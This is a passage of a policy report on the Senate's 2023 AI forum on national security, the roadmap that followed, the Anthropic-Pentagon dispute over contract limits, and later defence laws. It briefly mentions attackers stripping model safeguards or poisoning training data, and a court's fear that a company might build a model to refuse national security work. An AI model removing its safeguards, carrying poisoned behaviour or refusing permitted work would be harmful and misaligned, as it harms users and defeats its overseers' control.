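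### Testing and human control

Other guests wanted both rapid adoption and stronger checks. Wang proposed that Congress require tests before the Pentagon deployed AI, with stricter tests for riskier uses, so a back-office tool would need less scrutiny than one that gathers intelligence. He wrote that test and evaluation was standard for nearly all Pentagon equipment but did "not yet exist for AI". That is an exaggeration. Directive 3000.09 already required tests for autonomous weapons, though it didn't cover most other military AI.

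Wang took his approach from Order 14110 and the draft memorandum, both of which Patel and Toomey wanted to extend, so one of the most hawkish executives in the room was close to the civil-liberties lawyers on testing. His plan would have given the Pentagon better evidence about whether its systems worked and were biased. It didn't include public inventories, an independent overseer or a way for people to challenge decisions.

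Shanahan used the term "AI assurance" for a combination of testing, deliberate attempts to make a system fail, and the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. He wanted assurance to continue throughout a system's life, since developers keep updating the software. He saw no contradiction between assurance and speed. He thought the Pentagon was too averse to risk and wanted it to field early versions and improve them with feedback from users. Fielding early versions is sensible for a logistics tool, but much harder to justify for a weapon or a system that puts people on a watchlist.

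He also worried about an arms race. American and Chinese leaders each believed the other side was advancing quickly, and he feared that both would rush out systems that were "untested, unproven, and potentially unsafe". He recommended official talks and informal expert meetings, and wanted both to include defence representatives who had worked on AI themselves.

Schmidt was more worried about who else would get powerful models. Companies usually added safeguards at the end of training, and he thought a skilled attacker could remove them. He wanted thresholds, so that if a model could do a specified dangerous thing, people would stop and decide how to handle it. He didn't say which capabilities he meant or who would decide.

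Schmidt doubted that governments would agree to restrict what he called "robotic war", but he thought they could probably agree to require "meaningful human control" of weapons. The wording is similar to that of Directive 3000.09, but the requirement may be stricter. A commander who launches a drone swarm after careful thought has exercised judgement, but may have little control over what it does an hour later. Schmidt cited President Biden's meeting with China's president, Xi Jinping, in November 2023 as a hopeful sign, although the two leaders had announced talks on AI but no agreement about weapons.

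### Federal rules since the forum

Biden issued the separate memorandum on national security systems in October 2024. Its accompanying framework gave Patel and Toomey part of what they had asked for. It prohibited some uses of AI, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, and required a human to be involved in decisions about nuclear weapons. Agencies had to appoint chief AI officers and apply minimum practices to "high-impact" uses. But those officers could waive the practices, and the framework created no independent overseer.

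President Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. Three days later he ordered officials to review the policies that had resulted from it and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with his own. The review covered the national security memorandum, because Order 14110 had called for it. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued new general rules, which kept minimum practices for high-impact AI and again excluded national security systems. The exemptions in the 2022 Act didn't depend on the order, so its revocation didn't affect them.

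Independent oversight also weakened in January 2025, when Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving it without a quorum.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the arguments about surveillance and weapons came together in a dispute over the contract terms of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models and had no one at the forum. Military and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

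Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law hadn't anticipated. Hegseth objected to a supplier having what he called "veto power" over the department. On January 9, 2026, he ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms in every contract for AI services. In February he gave Anthropic a deadline and threatened either to designate it a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

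Anthropic still refused. On February 27 Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which lets the government exclude a supplier that might expose it to spying or sabotage. Hegseth also told defence contractors to stop doing business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military.

The Pentagon used two laws for the designation, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, and could enforce its restrictions only through the contract. The judge accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose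 another supplier.

A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one in September. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The California judge had seen no real basis to believe the company would sabotage its model. She also found that Anthropic couldn't alter Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it, but that doesn't fully address the majority's concern about how the company might design it.

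In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued the Pentagon's case on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He argued that the military faces operational uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to prefer other suppliers, but it doesn't by itself justify a ban on contractors' unrelated business with the company.

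The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a privacy group, supported Anthropic in the Washington case. Toomey was one of the lawyers on their *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2026), which called the Pentagon's promise to stick to lawful uses "cold comfort". The Defense Intelligence Agency, for example, had bought location data from Americans' smartphones, and its staff needed only internal approval to search it. AI could link the phones to names and combine their movements with web records and social media posts. The brief left out autonomous weapons, as Toomey mostly had in 2023.

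The exemptions matter more under "any lawful use" terms, partly because suppliers can't add limits of their own. People then depend on the law and the government's internal rules, and Patel and Toomey had shown that many of those rules did not cover national security. A company's terms are a poor substitute, since the company can change them and the Pentagon can buy from a competitor. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the Pentagon was close to completing such a switch for its classified work.

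On October 13, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018. A win for Anthropic would lift the penalties, but Congress would still have to decide whether to limit military uses of AI by law.

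### Talks on autonomous weapons

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for the kind of formal talks Shanahan had recommended. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a narrow form of the human control Schmidt thought possible, and it didn't cover drones or other conventional weapons.

Broader negotiations have been slower. Governments had discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for 13 years before a conference in Geneva agreed, on November 21, 2026, to begin drafting international rules. The United States and Russia had both resisted binding rules, and the conference left open whether these will be binding. Schmidt's doubt about restrictions still looks justified, because governments haven't yet accepted any limit on the weapons.

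## What reached the Senate's AI roadmap and the law

On May 15, 2024, five months after the last forum, the four hosts published their roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. It is a guide for Senate committees, not a bill, and has no legal force. The Senate AI Working Group presented it as a list of areas of consensus that both parties should consider. In most of its recommendations, the senators encourage a committee to consider, explore or develop something.

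### What the senators recommended for national security

The national security chapter takes up less than three pages. Its main recommendations were:

- **Cyber operations:** committees should write legislation to strengthen the use of AI in American cyber capabilities.
- **Talent:** the Pentagon and intelligence agencies should develop career paths and training in AI. Committees should press for fast security clearances and make it easier for outside experts to join the military at senior levels.
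- **Autonomous weapons:** committees should assess whether to write parts of the Pentagon's policy into law, or whether Congress needs notice when the Pentagon develops or deploys such weapons.
- **Export controls:** committees should consider security mechanisms built into advanced chips, and work out when to restrict exports of powerful AI systems.
- **Secrecy:** committees should decide when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as it does with nuclear weapons information.
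- **Artificial general intelligence (AGI):** committees should define the term, which roughly means AI that matches people across most tasks, and assess how likely and how risky it is.

The senators listed 12 defence funding priorities in a different chapter, on innovation. These included secure software for autonomous vehicles and weapons, more computing power inside the Pentagon, and AI for logistics. The senators also wanted to make data from military sensors easier to use for machine learning, which was close to Wang's request for AI-ready data. They gave no dollar amount for any of the 12 and supported funding them only as part of "any emergency appropriations for AI".

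The guests' complaints about purchasing had much less effect. The senators supported buying AI systems faster once they had met testing standards, and using AI tools to help officials apply the purchasing rules. They made no recommendation on programs of record, the colors of money or Karp's commercial mandate. This was a large omission, because Allen had told them that the Pentagon's own processes were the bigger barrier.

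### Where the $32 billion came from

The roadmap's best-known number is $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence. Schmidt asked for the same amount in his statement for the ninth forum, but he described it as something "we proposed at the NSCAI", which had reported in 2021. The senators may therefore not have taken the figure from his statement.

Schumer had also endorsed the figure weeks before the ninth forum. At the second forum, on October 24, 2023, he told reporters that participants had agreed the government should spend "at least $32 billion", according to FedScoop's *Sen. Chuck Schumer's second AI Insight Forum covers increased R&D funding* (2023). Ylli Bajraktari, who had been the NSCAI's executive director and now ran Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project, attended that forum and told FedScoop that the government couldn't "dump a lot of money all at once". The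 roadmap's appendix gives the commission's schedule as $8 billion in fiscal 2024, $16 billion in 2025 and $32 billion from 2026.

By December, Wang had already cited a news report about Schumer's plan and asked Congress to prioritize his requests as it discussed "upwards of $30 billion" a year. But most of the money he wanted was for the Pentagon, and the $32 billion excluded defence.

The senators had committed to the target before the ninth forum, so it can't have originated there, though Schmidt may have strengthened their commitment. The $32 billion target was nearly six times President Biden's whole AI request for fiscal 2024, which Wang put at $5.5 billion.

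The NSCAI set a separate target for the Pentagon to spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research by 2025. Karp's figure of $8.42 billion was close, but he wanted the money spent on commercial software. The senators included the civilian target in the roadmap but not the military one.

### The other requests

The same problem affects most of the forum's requests. The table compares what guests wanted with the roadmap and with earlier proposals.

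| Subject | What guests wanted | In the roadmap | Before the forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence AI funding | Karp, Wang, Shanahan and Allen wanted more | Yes, without amounts | NSCAI |
| Talent and careers | Allen, Shanahan and Portman wanted better training or career paths | Yes | Fiscal 2020 NDAA; NSCAI |
| Security clearances | Guests discussed faster clearances, according to Flournoy | Yes | NSCAI |
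| Cyber capabilities | Portman and Rozanski promoted AI for cyber operations | Yes | Fiscal 2023 NDAA; NSCAI |
| Autonomous weapons | Tseng and Fanning supported the existing directive | Committees to consider making parts of it law | A notice requirement in the fiscal 2024 NDAA |
| Export controls | Fanning wanted rules that allow work with allies | Committees to consider new controls | NSCAI; 2022 chip rules |
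| Testing | Wang, Rozanski and Shanahan wanted more | Yes, for federal purchases | NSCAI; Order 14110 |
| Safeguards for defence and intelligence AI | Patel and Toomey wanted binding rules | No specific recommendation | NSCAI |

The senators sometimes used the roadmap to recommend measures they had already backed. On talent, they asked the Pentagon to develop the career paths set out in section 230 of the fiscal 2020 NDAA. According to Portman's footnotes, that section came from a bill that he and Heinrich had got through Congress, so Heinrich was asking the Pentagon to carry out a law he had helped to write. Portman also urged the senators to establish the National AI Research Resource. They agreed, but Heinrich, Young and Rounds had already sponsored a bill to do it.

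The discussion itself more plausibly influenced the outcome on security clearances. Shanahan's statement mentions clearances only as an advantage that traditional contractors already have, but Flournoy told Miller that the subject came up in the discussion. The NSCAI had already recommended clearance reform in 2021, however.

Fanning and the senators both addressed export controls, but with different aims. Fanning, whose members sell aircraft and weapons abroad, wanted rules that would let American firms exchange data and models with allied countries. The senators supported joint development with allies, but most of their export proposals would add restrictions. Allen had studied chip controls closely but didn't include them among his four requests.

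Patel and Toomey got the least of what they had asked for. In other chapters, the senators wrote that AI shouldn't infringe constitutional rights, and they supported a federal privacy law that would cover data brokers. Patel had asked for a privacy law. But the senators made no recommendation on the national security exemptions, the main subject of both lawyers' statements. The senators also wanted legislation to expand the use of data analytics at the Justice Department and DHS to fight drug trafficking, without mentioning safeguards. Patel had spent much of her statement on the failures of DHS's existing tools.

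The senators encouraged committees to find ways to consult federal employees about the AI systems agencies buy, much as Biggs had asked. Guests at the third forum, on the workforce, had made a similar point. But the senators also supported easier immigration for highly skilled workers, which Fanning wanted and Biggs opposed.

### Spending over protections

Civil society groups mostly disliked the roadmap. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected 20 responses. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had attended the second forum, saw "deep giveaways for defense projects" and only lip service to civil rights. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, called the forums "a stalling tactic".

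Cody Venzke, a lawyer at the ACLU, made the criticism most relevant to the ninth forum. He said the senators supported more money for military and intelligence AI but proposed almost nothing that would require safeguards for surveillance, watchlists, border searches or lethal force. This is accurate, since the senators proposed only assessing whether to put the weapons policy into law and offered no specific protection for the other three uses. The word "giveaways" is less fair, because the defence list had no amounts and couldn't release any money.

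Some people approved of the roadmap. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, thought it would help the United States avoid Europe's mistakes. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, liked much of it but thought the senators had gone too far on export controls and on treating AI like nuclear secrets. Chris Lewis, president of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, valued the forums for educating senators, but he found too little on competition in the roadmap and no plan for lasting oversight.

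The senators defended their approach by writing that they meant to "complement" the usual committee process, not replace it, because AI doesn't fit within any one committee's jurisdiction. In *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, accepted that this was normal but feared it would delay rules until it was too late. The institute proposed specific laws, including one to turn Directive 3000.09 into statute and replace "appropriate levels of human judgment" with "meaningful human control".

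Leaving the work to committees also made it much easier to pass AI law for defence than for civilian uses, an effect the senators didn't discuss. The armed services committees pass a major bill every year, which gives them a regular opportunity to legislate on AI, while the committees responsible for privacy and civil rights have no equivalent. Congress has passed some civilian AI law since, notably the Take It Down Act of 2025 against intimate images published without consent.

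### What Congress enacted

The fiscal 2024 NDAA came too early to count as a result of the forum. Congress sent it to the president on December 14, 2023, eight days after the forum, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds Passage of NDAA* (2023). The act already required the Pentagon to notify Congress of any change to Directive 3000.09, so the senators' later suggestion of notifications built on existing law.

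Several closer matches appear in later laws, including the fiscal 2025 NDAA (enacted in December 2024), the reconciliation law of July 2025, and the fiscal 2026 NDAA (enacted in December 2025).

| Law | Provision | Similar request |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 NDAA | Regular reports to Congress on lethal autonomous weapons | The roadmap |
| Fiscal 2025 NDAA | A programme to make AI systems easier for people to use | Shanahan, Rozanski |
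| Fiscal 2025 NDAA | A trial of AI to organise work at depots and shipyards | The roadmap's item on logistics |
| 2025 reconciliation law | $250 million for Cyber Command's AI work | Portman, the roadmap |
| 2025 reconciliation law | $124 million for AI at the Pentagon's test resource centre | Wang, Rozanski |
| Fiscal 2026 NDAA | A Pentagon team to set common standards for assessing AI models | Wang, Shanahan |
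| Fiscal 2026 NDAA | Security requirements for the AI systems that the Pentagon buys | Rozanski |
| Fiscal 2026 NDAA | A committee to prepare the Pentagon for advanced AI, including AGI | The roadmap |

Testing is one of the stronger matches between what was said at the forum and what followed. Wang asked for money for testing, and Rozanski predicted it would be "the biggest bottleneck" in buying AI. Rozanski also warned that attackers could poison a model's training data or steal the model, and the 2026 security requirements address such threats.

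Congress did less on autonomous weapons, and neither act turned Directive 3000.09 into law. In May 2026 Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican who chairs an Armed Services subcommittee, said the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Her concern suggests that reports to Congress may not be enough.

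Congress never provided the civilian research money. Under the NSCAI's schedule, spending was to reach $32 billion in fiscal 2026. That year Congress gave the National Science Foundation, a main funder of university research on AI, $8.75 billion for its work in all sciences, down from $9.06 billion in 2024. The reconciliation law included $150 million for the Department of Energy to develop AI models for science, less than half of 1 percent of the target. The bill to establish the National AI Research Resource also failed to pass in the Congress that produced the roadmap.

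The roadmap's biggest civilian promise failed, while several defence items got money or legal backing. This outcome supports the critics' complaint about priorities more strongly than the roadmap's text did, although the four senators who wrote it can't control what Congress funds.

### Whether the forum made a difference

A law can match a request without being caused by it. The reconciliation law, for example, funded cyber and testing work that guests had promoted, but Republicans passed it with no Democratic votes. Schumer and Heinrich, two of the roadmap's four authors, voted against it.

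The fiscal 2026 NDAA also made changes to purchasing that several guests would have welcomed, such as giving one executive authority over a group of related weapons programs. Those changes owed more to bills from the leaders of the armed services committees, Senator Roger Wicker and Representatives Mike Rogers and Adam Smith, than to the roadmap, which had hardly mentioned purchasing.

The companies also had other ways to reach Congress. In April 2023 a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee, with Rounds present, heard from Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, and Jason Matheny, a former NSCAI commissioner. Schimpf testified to a House subcommittee on defence innovation less than three months before the forum (*Statement of Brian Schimpf*, 2023). When Scale AI (2024) urged Congress to include its priorities in an end-of-year package, it listed a Senate forum alongside several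 committee hearings, House roundtables and "numerous engagements" with members and staff. A provision that Wang wanted could have come through any of these.

The forum's most plausible route of influence is through its hosts. Rounds later chaired the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity and held a hearing on AI in military cyber operations, published as *Senate Hearing 119-107*. He and his co-authors had asked for legislation on that subject. But he came to the hearing straight from a closed briefing by Cyber Command and two Pentagon technology offices, where he probably learned more about cyber operations than he had from the forum's 21 guests in one afternoon.

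A sponsor or committee report crediting the forum with a particular provision would be stronger evidence. Without that, it is reasonable to think the forum helped some senators understand the subject and gave existing proposals more support, but it is much harder to argue that any of these provisions exists because of it.

### The current defence bill and chip exports

Export controls were the main part of the roadmap's security agenda that Congress was still debating in December 2026. Shortly before the roadmap came out, House members introduced the ENFORCE Act, which would have made it easier to restrict exports of AI systems. The bill didn't become law in that Congress. In 2025 the Senate's version of the defence bill would have made chipmakers serve American customers before buyers in China, but negotiators removed that requirement from the final text.

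Supporters of tighter export controls tried again in June 2026. In FDD Action's coalition letter, *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026), they asked congressional leaders, including Schumer, to add five provisions to the fiscal 2027 bill. They argued that the provisions would close critical gaps in the existing controls.

Chinese companies can use restricted chips through cloud services without importing them, a gap that American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* describes. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring such remote access under export controls. The Commerce Department has since issued its own rule, which took effect on November 19. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting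 GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Another proposal, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to include a way to confirm their location, similar to the on-chip security that the senators asked committees to study in 2024. O'Bagy, of the industry group TechNet, warned that new controls could hurt American companies and speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. TechNet's members could lose sales, but the risk is real. Whether it outweighs the benefit of the controls depends partly on how quickly China could replace American chips.

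The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) that, as of December 3, Congress was still considering stricter chip export controls for the defence bill and lawmakers were seeking Trump's approval.
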